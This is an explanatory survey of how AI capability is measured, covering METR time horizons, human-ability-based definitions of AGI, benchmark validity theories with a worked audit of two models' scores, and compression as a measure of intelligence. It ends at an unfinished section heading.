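*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) measures the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert needs for it, a unit that people already understand. The researchers timed people on a varied set of software and reasoning tasks, gave the same tasks to AI systems, and found that the time people took strongly predicted whether a system would succeed. METR then fitted an S-shaped curve to each system's results. A system's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its curve predicts success in half the attempts.

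In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks of the kind in METR's collection that take a person five hours. It does not mean that the model worked for five hours, or that it could reliably replace a programmer for a morning. A company that needs a success rate of 99% would have to give the model much shorter tasks.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how the measure began to become unreliable for the most capable models. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had estimated the human time without timing anyone. Even after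 METR enlarged its collection in January, relatively few tasks were beyond the latest models.

The trend is more secure than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. Counting failed human attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The check could not rule out that METR had used stronger experts for harder tasks, which might affect the doubling time as well.

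The shape of even a reliable trend depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by a steady 0.55 units a year. By their conversion, the same progress multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, so it is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which every unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer. Terman and Merrill had the same problem with IQ in 1937. Researchers can often say with confidence that a new model is better than an old one, but "twice as capable" has no clear meaning unless it refers to something like twice the task length.

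In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Performance continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a program can check, but results were weaker on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

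Training methods probably explain part of this gap. Developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a program can check them. Epoch AI found that progress had recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can choose a promising research direction. Tasks that are hard to check are also expensive to include in an index, because an expert has to read every answer.

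## 2023 to 2026: human ability models as definitions of general AI

Capability indexes inherit the gaps of the benchmarks they combine. Some researchers have therefore started with a list of human abilities and looked for a test of each. They hope the list will also settle what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that companies use freely. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test.

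### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

Most of these lists draw on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which combines Carroll's 1993 hierarchy with the theory of fluid and crystallised ability that Cattell developed with his student John Horn. It keeps Carroll's three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

Carroll worked upwards from test scores in more than 460 data sets. People who are good at continuing number series also tend to be good at picture matrices, so analysts infer a narrow ability, induction. People who are good at induction tend to be good at deduction too, which suggests a broad ability, fluid reasoning. The broad abilities also correlate, which suggests *g*. Horn, after whom the model is partly named, never accepted this last step.

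*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from a review by the psychologist Kevin McGrew:

- fluid reasoning
- general knowledge and specialised knowledge
- mathematics, and reading and writing
- short-term memory and long-term memory
- vision, hearing, smell, touch and the sense of one's own movement
- speed of thought, of reaction and of movement
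- physical coordination

Since the late 1990s, publishers have revised almost all the major individual intelligence tests to fit this model. A great deal of human data therefore supports it, though some of that support comes from tests designed to agree with it.

### Hendrycks and colleagues' definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. McGrew is one of its 33 authors. The paper leaves out smell, touch and bodily skill, merges the two kinds of knowledge, and splits long-term memory into storage and retrieval. Each of the resulting ten domains is worth 10 points, and a system that gets all 100 is an AGI.

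| Domain | One of its tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | top mark in US exams for advanced high-school students | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | essays worth at least 4 out of 6 on a graduate admission test | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | more than 95% on GSM8K | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Raven's matrices, in words and in pictures | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | questions about a film of up to three hours | 2 | 4 |
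| Long-term memory storage | the plot of a short story, 48 hours later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | uses for a pencil, as many as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | finding a way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | drawing circles with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storage because testers had to ask about the material in a new session, with external tools switched off. A language model does not normally change while people use it, so it loses whatever it learned in one session unless other software saves it.

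The definition lists tasks rather than fixed questions. Anyone can mark a system by hand, and two people may reach different totals. Graders should also reword questions in case the system has memorised the answers. Small details of a test can affect the score too. GPT-5 got no point for adaptation, which requires fewer than 15 errors in the Wisconsin card-sorting test. But when Haznitrama and colleagues gave GPT-5 their own versions of that test, it found all six rules in one and all eight in another, and more than 80% of its choices were correct.

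In August 2026, the definition's official page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% figure is therefore out of date for the best systems and can neither support nor refute what Huang and Brockman said about Astra.

The reference person is also more capable than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks require competition algebra, multivariable calculus and a score on Raven's matrices in the top tenth of the population. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% stands for someone who has mastered everything on the list, not for a typical college graduate. They give no total for an actual person, so readers can't see how far below 100 a typical graduate would score.

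### What the weights do

Suppose one system scores 6 out of 10 in every domain, and another scores 10 in six domains but 0 in working memory, storage, vision and hearing. Both total 60. The table compares them with GPT-4 and GPT-5 under three sets of weights.

| Weights | Even system | Uneven system | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for each domain | 60 | 60 | 27 | 57 |
| 20% each for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning; 20% shared by the rest | 60 | 87 | 39 | 79 |
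| 40% for storage; 60% shared by the rest | 60 | 40 | 18 | 38 |

The second set of weights might suit an employer who wants short written answers, and the third an employer who wants an assistant to stay on one project for months. Changing the weights moves GPT-5's score from 38 to 79 without any change in what it can do. But no weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well in all ten domains. The finding that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 is therefore much more secure than any estimate of how far either model is from 100.

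Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally because they did not know which abilities matter most in AI. Tests of fluid reasoning predict a person's results on many other tests, but they saw no guarantee that this holds for machines. The weights within the domains are harder to defend. For example, a natural and responsive voice is worth 3 points and planning is worth 1.

An average also lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another, an objection that *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) raises. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system unable to retain new information could be called generally intelligent, however high it scored on speed.

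One remedy is to multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root. The even system keeps its 60%, while the uneven system and GPT-5 fall to zero. But if GPT-5's storage score rose from 0% to 1%, its total would jump from 0% to 39%, so this formula is far too sensitive near zero. The better solution is to publish the ten scores alongside the total, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

The CHC model does not settle which domains belong on the list either. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keeps only five of the model's domains, including sensory and motor skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues excluded.

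### DeepMind's levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) had already proposed a scale with no list of abilities. It classifies a system by how well it performs and by whether it is narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs |
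| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

To be rated at a given level, a general system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" and thought that no public system had reached "Competent AGI".

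The scale is stricter than it looks because it compares systems only with "skilled" people. A system that writes Finnish better than half of all fluent Finnish writers is only competent, although it writes it better than nearly everyone in the world. Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, so two people can accept the scale and still disagree about how to rate a particular system. In another criticism, reported in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scale has only two grades of generality. They propose five, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

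DeepMind's next proposal supplied a list of abilities. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, name ten faculties. They took these from experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as from test scores, so they depend less than Hendrycks and colleagues on correlations between people. Eight are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
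- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on many unpublished tasks for each faculty and giving people the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. These people should be a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The result is a profile showing what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. The profile has no total score, so nobody has to weight the ten faculties, though someone still has to combine the tasks within each one.

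According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings. Few people would meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would be. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still be more capable overall than most of the people sampled.

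The proposal included no results for any real system. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public contest to design tests for five of the abilities. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including built-in tools, but looking up a historical date on the internet doesn't test a system's memory. They left this problem to the designers of each test.

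### Why human categories may not fit machines

CHC is a model of how people differ. It is based on factor analysis, which can detect an ability only if some people have more of it than others. Nearly every adult can see that a cup is behind a box, so a psychologist would drop this item from an adult intelligence test, even though a robot may fail it. Carroll's categories may therefore leave out abilities that all people share and machines lack.

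The categories can also group things that are separate in a machine. A person's thinking speed is a fairly stable trait, but a language model's response speed depends partly on the chips and the network. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, the same model could count as closer to AGI when run on a faster computer. Burnell and colleagues report speed separately for this reason. They also don't divide memory into short-term and long-term, because that division describes the brain and may not apply to AI.

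Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare the use of human tests on AI to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The device may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their main argument is that researchers interpret such scores without first checking for measurement invariance between people and AI systems. Formally, invariance requires that

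F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where X is the test score, ξ is the level of the trait, g is the group a test taker belongs to (not the general factor), and F gives the probabilities of the possible scores. If two test takers have the same level of the trait, the group they belong to should make no difference to their chances of any particular score.

In the simplest model, the score on item *i* is

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

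Here α<sub>i</sub> is the score of someone with an average level of the trait (ξ = 0), the loading λ<sub>i</sub> is how much the score rises with the trait, and ε<sub>i</sub> is error. To check for invariance, researchers estimate α and λ separately in each group and compare them.

A test of memory for digits shows how invariance can fail. Suppose people hear up to 20 digits and repeat as many as they can, and their scores follow 7 + 1.5ξ, where ξ is working memory in standard deviations from the average. In people, this score is also evidence of reasoning ability, because many problems require keeping several things in mind at once. A short computer program that stores the list and prints it will always score 20. By the human formula, its working memory is (20 − 7)/1.5, or 8.7 standard deviations above average, but the program can do nothing else. Its loading, the coefficient of ξ, is zero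 because it would score 20 whatever its level of the trait.

Something similar may have happened to GPT-4. It got full marks for working memory with text but zero for on-the-spot reasoning, although the two abilities are closely correlated in people. GPT-5 handled long documents better than GPT-4 but got the same working memory score, because the test's short lists were too easy to show the improvement.

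Hendrycks and colleagues also use the Stroop test, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells another colour, such as "red" printed in blue. People slow down because they can't help reading the word. To get the point for naming objects quickly, a system must be slowed by less than 90 milliseconds when the word and ink don't match. A program that took exactly a minute over every word would pass, because the mismatch would add no time.

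Sühr and colleagues' own evidence comes mostly from personality tests. These tests balance statements such as "I am outgoing" with opposites such as "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of the opposites. A model that strongly agrees with everything therefore gets 5 for the first statement and 1 for the second, an average of 3. Human averages range from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks like a normal person's, and some fairly large models seem to answer this way. This is good evidence against personality scores for AI, but weaker evidence against ability tests, where a system can't get the right answers by agreeing with everything.

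Invariance can also fail between two AI models. Of the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set, 1,763 are on law and 303 on chemistry. If further training raises a model's law score by 20 percentage points, its average over all the questions rises by about 2.5 points. The same gain in chemistry raises it by about 0.4 points. Sühr and colleagues see no reason why law should be a better indicator of general intelligence.

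They want researchers to define traits on which AI systems actually differ, and to test theories about those traits with predictions that could easily fail. They acknowledge that choosing a sample of models is a serious obstacle. Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a known population, but nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. Thousands of models are public, many of them derived from the same few, and new ones keep replacing old ones.

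### Human abilities as a checklist

Defenders of these lists of human abilities can reply that they don't need a theory of how the machine's mind works. Companies build these systems to do work that people do now, and this work depends on human abilities. If an assistant forgets how a client wants the accounts laid out, the client has a problem, whatever the cause. Burnell and colleagues similarly argue that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably fail at some tasks that most people can do. They add that researchers still have to show how each faculty affects real work.

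This reply works for tests that are themselves samples of useful work, such as transcribing speech in a noisy room or applying a client's instructions a week later. Hendrycks and colleagues' list contains many of these. But few employers need anyone to complete Raven's matrices or repeat nonsense words. Such tests matter only because of what they predict in people, and researchers would have to establish again what they predict in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this, since they treat Raven's matrices as a test of abstract induction and not as a guide to overall intelligence.

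Even a good checklist of human abilities will miss faults that people rarely have. For example, changing the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can change a language model's answer. An employer would want to know this before letting the model choose between suppliers, but psychologists had little reason to list resistance to this fault as a broad human ability.

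## 2021 to 2026: validity standards for AI benchmarks

Since Raji and colleagues criticised benchmarks of general ability in 2021, several groups have tried to work out which checks a benchmark needs before anyone can claim that it measures an ability. For example, a designer can shuffle the answer options and run the benchmark again to see whether their order affects a model's score.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

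Bean and colleagues looked at how many of these checks researchers already make. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to discard most of these as off-topic, and 29 specialists reviewed the remaining 522 and kept 445.

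A specialist then answered 21 questions about each paper, such as where its test questions came from. A second specialist repeated the work for 46 papers. Their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement, so the results are approximate.

| What the paper did | Share |
|---|---|
| defined the property it measured | 78.2% |
| gave a widely agreed definition (among papers with a definition) | 52.2% |
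| offered evidence that the benchmark measures that property | 53.4% |
| compared the benchmark with others for a similar property | 35.2% |
| reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

About a fifth of the papers gave no definition, and 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. A contested definition is not necessarily a fault, because readers can disagree with a definition of reasoning and still know what the researchers meant, but the 16% is harder to excuse. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so these percentages may not apply to them.

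Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- *Define the property*, including what the definition leaves out.
- *Measure only that property.* If a test of reasoning also requires facts, first check whether the model knows the facts.
- *Choose representative questions.* Examiners who set a contest without calculators pick numbers that are easy to work with, so success on it does not predict success with large numbers.
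- *Acknowledge the limits of reused material.*
- *Prepare for contamination*, for example by keeping some questions secret.
- *Use statistics to compare models.*
- *Analyse the errors.* If most of them come from the answer format, the test needs changing.
- *Justify the claim* that the benchmark measures the property.

### Three accounts of validity

The last recommendation assumes some idea of what it means for a test to measure a property, and theorists of testing disagree about that. Suppose a law firm wants an AI model for legal research. It tests two models on 500 questions. For each question, the model must identify which conclusion follows from a few rules and facts. Model A gets 80% right and model B gets 82%. The company that sells B says B is better at reasoning.

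For Cronbach and Meehl, reasoning gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws. The firm would need results from many models to use this account, because the laws describe patterns across test takers. In people, reasoning correlates with working memory, so models that do well on the 500 questions should also do well on tests of working memory. If the network treats emotional intelligence as separate from reasoning, scores on tests of the two should be nearly unrelated.

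**An argument from the score to its use.** Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks people to write out every inference between the answers and the final claim, with the assumptions behind it, and then to judge whether the whole argument is plausible. The firm's argument might have five steps:

1. The marking program recorded the answers correctly.
2. The 500 questions represent other questions of the same kind.
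3. Models succeed on such questions by reasoning, and not by remembering them.
4. Legal research depends on this kind of reasoning.
5. Buying B will therefore benefit the firm and its clients.

Kane's method develops the work of Messick, who also counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Messick distinguished harm caused by a bad test from harm caused by an accurate one. If the firm rejects A because the program misread A's answers, the test is at fault. If the scores are right and the firm dismisses its junior researchers, any objection is to the firm's policy.

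*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets two conditions for a valid test. The attribute being measured must exist, and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. To meet them, the firm would have to find the mechanism in the models that does the reasoning and show that it produced B's extra two points. Researchers could, for example, weaken that mechanism and see whether B starts to fail the benchmark's questions while still answering questions that need only memory.

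The accounts can disagree about the same test. Suppose B is a larger model, and larger models do better at everything. The predicted correlation with working memory will appear, and only the prediction about emotional intelligence will fail. Under Kane's method, the firm may still have a good argument for buying B if larger models also do better legal research. Borsboom and colleagues would deny that the test measures reasoning unless size improves scores through some real capacity to reason.

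### Freiesleben's case for networks

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that the nomological network is the best of the three accounts for language models. He thinks the causal account demands too much. Researchers studying the inside of neural networks have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris or the addition of numbers, and demonstrating a mechanism for reasoning in general would take much stronger evidence. Kane's method can be used to check whether each step is justified, but it gives little help with deciding what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that claims about abstract properties typically need a nomological network to support them.

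Networks are also easier to test in AI than in psychology, because researchers can easily run more benchmarks on the same model, while psychologists can rarely give the same people dozens of tests. Freiesleben would start with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities and write a benchmark for each narrow task under reasoning, such as continuing a number series. He would then combine the results into a reasoning score and check whether its correlations match those the theory predicts. If they do not, he would usually suspect the benchmark before the theory.

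The best objection comes from Borsboom and colleagues, whom Freiesleben quotes: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Two benchmarks can rank models alike for reasons unrelated to the ability they are meant to measure. Desai and colleagues studied what produces such agreement among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Rankings were especially similar across benchmarks that use another language model to mark free-form answers, whatever those benchmarks were supposed to measure. A group of benchmarks could therefore fit a predicted network partly because of how researchers mark them.

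Freiesleben replies that if a real cause exists, it will produce correlations, so a test without the predicted ones has failed at least a necessary condition. The reply is sound, but it means that correlations are better evidence against a test than for it. Desai and colleagues used them to expose a flaw in BBQ, a test of social bias whose accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

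Correlations can also distinguish two properties when benchmark designers have thought about how they differ. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it needlessly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second, as the designers of the over-refusal benchmarks had expected.

Freiesleben advises suspecting the benchmark first when a prediction fails, which makes it easy to explain the failure away. Loose networks in psychology already had this weakness. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes giving up such networks and judging theories by how well they explain the evidence. A less drastic remedy is to add experiments to the network. Messick thought that experiments, and direct study of how test takers reach their answers, probably reveal more than correlations do. An experiment might test,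 for example, a theory's prediction that extra training in logic will improve a model's answers to the firm's 500 questions but leave its vocabulary unchanged. If the network includes predictions like this, Freiesleben's account seems the most useful of the three for designing a benchmark.

### Starting from the claim or from the ability

People usually have to work with benchmarks that already exist. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore start with the claim that someone wants to make and ask three questions about it:

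- Is it about something that people can observe directly, such as accuracy on a set of questions, or about a construct?
- Is it about the same thing that the benchmark measured?
- If not, does the score support it directly, or only by way of a construct in between?

For the firm, "B will do well on more questions like these" is an observable claim close to the test. "B will do better legal research" is also observable, but it probably depends on both tasks requiring reasoning, so it also needs evidence that they do. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a poor measure of reasoning can still support a narrower claim, which is a sensible alternative to dividing benchmarks into valid and invalid ones.

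Wang and colleagues start with abilities, because nobody can test a general-purpose system on every task users will give it. Their construct-oriented evaluation has three stages. To evaluate a medical assistant, researchers would first identify the abilities it needs, such as communication and clinical reasoning, by consulting experts or analysing test results. They would then write questions that depend on those abilities and little else. Finally, they would check that the results are stable and predict outcomes that matter, such as user satisfaction.

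The third stage can show that the scores predicted satisfaction in the practices researchers studied, but a new practice may need an ability that nobody put on the list. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far in believing that excellent results on the right abilities would let people confidently predict a system's performance even in medical practices that do not exist yet.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power (2025)* applies the approach to existing questions, using 18 scales for the demands that a question makes. According to *Scales++ (2025)*, GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on scales such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. A question about finding the way out of a building might get 4 for spatial reasoning and 0 for natural science. If a model mostly fails questions with high spatial ratings, researchers can expect it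 to fail new questions with high spatial ratings too. The ratings depend on how well GPT-4o judges what a question requires, and a question may demand something different from a machine than from a person.

### Adding size and error to the statistics

The statistical model with which Kearns tried to separate size from ability is called the structured capabilities model. It combines scaling laws, which predict performance from a language model's size but make no allowance for faults in a particular test, with factor analysis, which allows for such faults but ignores size. In simplified form, his equations are

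c<sub>jk</sub> = w<sub>k</sub> log n<sub>j</sub> + u<sub>jk</sub>

s<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> L<sub>ik</sub> c<sub>jk</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

- *c<sub>jk</sub>* is language model *j*'s level of capability *k*, and *n<sub>j</sub>* is its number of parameters.
- *w<sub>k</sub>* is how much that capability grows with size, and *u<sub>jk</sub>* allows two models of the same size to differ.
- *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the score on test *i*, after a conversion that allows for guessing and turns the usual S-shaped curve into a straight line.
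- *L<sub>ik</sub>* is how much the test depends on the capability, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is error, such as trouble with an odd answer format.

Kearns used the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tests from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained. In the structured model, which included both the S-shaped curve and model size, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Leaving out size barely changed these shares (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve rather than size seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Two measures of fit that penalise complexity were better with size included, while four others were slightly better without it.

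Kearns also left out each test in turn and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the left-out test to learn how its scores depend on those capabilities, and then predicted the top 20%.

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Earlier method, based on principal components | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The structured model beat the earlier method on 12 of the 19 tests, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). One test, on the order of events in time, accounted for about 70% of the average advantage. Both methods beat model size alone on all 19 tests, so the scores contain useful information about a model beyond its size. It is still unclear whether the structured model extracts that information better.

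### Sound studies that do not join up

Even good evidence for every step in the firm's argument may not be enough. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, expresses the problem as

Warr(C<sub>1</sub>) ∧ Warr(C<sub>2</sub>) ⇏ Warr(C<sub>2</sub> ∘ C<sub>1</sub>)

Here Warr(C) means that the evidence is good enough for inference C. The formula means that evidence can be good enough for each of two inferences but not for the combined inference, in which one follows the other.

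Suppose one study finds that model B answers legal questions well when given the relevant text, and another finds that few errors reach clients when lawyers check memos from a research tool built on B. Together, these studies do not show that B's legal reasoning makes the tool safe, because the first tested B alone, with the law supplied, while the second tested B with a search engine and human reviewers. The low error rate may be due to the lawyers, and it supports using the tool equally well with or without the benchmark result from the first study.

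Reynolds recommends checking whether two studies match in what they tested, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Where they differ, someone has to supply evidence that the difference does not matter. Vendors of legal research tools had skipped this step when they advertised that the way their products worked prevented invented content. A later evaluation found invented content in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

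Reynolds concedes that Kane's method already allows for these checks. Kane wrote that an argument is only as strong as its weakest link, which assumes that the links form a chain. The reminder to check that they do is useful in AI, where one company may run the benchmark, another build the product and a third use it.

### An audit of 80% and 82%

The firm can begin its audit with chance. If the 500 questions are a random sample of similar questions, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

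SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points, for A and 1.7 for B. A range of about two standard errors either way is 76.5% to 83.5% for A and 78.6% to 85.4% for B. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points, so B's true advantage could be anywhere from −2.9 to 6.9 points, though the measured gap is 2. Under the same assumption, it would take about 3,000 questions to distinguish a gap of this size from chance.

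But both models answered the same questions, so the firm can learn more by looking at where they disagreed. If they disagreed on only 14 questions and B was right on 12 of them, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If instead they disagreed on 130, with B right on 70 and A on 60, the standard error is 2.3 points, and the firm still can't tell which model would do better on new questions of the same kind.

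*Coverage.* None of the 500 questions requires a model to find the relevant law or notice that a fact is missing, so the test covers only part of legal reasoning. The total also hides a pattern:

| Kind of question | Number | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules agree | 400 | 320 (80%) | 390 (97.5%) |
| The rules conflict | 100 | 80 (80%) | 20 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 400 (80%) | 410 (82%) |

Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. It is therefore misleading to say that B reasons better, even about the kinds of reasoning the test covers. If most of the firm's work involves conflicting rules, the test results favour A.

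To check how the test agrees with others, the firm finds results for 30 other models. Their scores on this test correlate at 0.80 with scores on another reasoning test and at 0.79 with scores on a test of legal knowledge. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern for reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The test may measure reasoning, knowledge or a general ability that affects both, and the firm has no good basis for saying which.

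*Prediction.* The firm gives both models 60 research tasks from old cases, and lawyers judge the memos without knowing which model wrote them. They accept 44 of A's memos (73%) and 41 of B's (68%). The 5-point gap has a standard error of about 8 points, so the firm can't tell from this trial which model is better at its work. It also can't tell whether scores on the 500-question test predict good research, because that would require running the same trial with many models.

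The trial does support the modest claim that, even after allowing for chance, either model can probably write an acceptable memo for more than half of such cases, but the firm could have concluded this without the benchmark.

### When the benchmark expires first

Engineers can reply that validation takes too long. Leading models more than tripled their pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months, and a careful study of what the scores predict could take that long. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that nearly half were saturated and that older benchmarks were more likely to be.

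The share of benchmarks that count as saturated depends on how one defines saturation. Akhtar and colleagues compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the uncertainty in their scores. They calculated that uncertainty from the square root of the number of questions, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. A 500-question test therefore counts as having about 22 questions, which raises the standard error of an 80% score from 1.8 points to 8.5. When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little. The engineers' complaint does not depend on the exact share, because a benchmark can stop being useful for comparing the best models well before anyone has validated it.

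The reply is strongest against checks of prediction, which require real work and people to judge it. Checks of agreement are much quicker. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours of computing on a high-end chip, and they published their data, so the designer of a new benchmark can test some of the same models and compare the results. Their main findings also held when they analysed older and newer models separately. Speed does not justify leaving out the uncertainty of a score, because a rough estimate can be calculated from just the score and the number of questions.

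## 1999 to 2026: compression as a measure of intelligence and as a proposed limit

Every benchmark so far has needed tasks and a scoring rule. Researchers can also evaluate a language model without writing any questions, by measuring how well it predicts text it has not seen. Some theorists regard this as a measure of intelligence, because a program that predicts text well can also compress it. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI companies use the same measure to decide when to hold back.

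### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. After each token, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model that has read the first three words gives "chocolate" a probability of 1/4, a compressor needs log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits to record the word. If the probability is 1/1,024, it needs 10 bits.

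A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to these lengths. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch for each possible next token, and the length of each stretch equals that token's probability. It then divides the actual token's stretch in the same proportions as the probabilities for the following token, and so on. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the last stretch has a length of 1/64, and it takes about 6 bits to write down a number inside it. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the three tokens exactly.

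The average surprise per token is

L = −(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln P(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub> … x<sub>i−1</sub>)

where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the log-perplexity. Developers also call it the pretraining loss, because pretraining, the first stage of training, consists of adjusting the model to make it smaller. The formula uses natural logarithms, so a loss of 0.693 equals one bit per token. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, point out that training a language model is therefore the same as training a compressor.

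### Mahoney's test and the Hutter Prize

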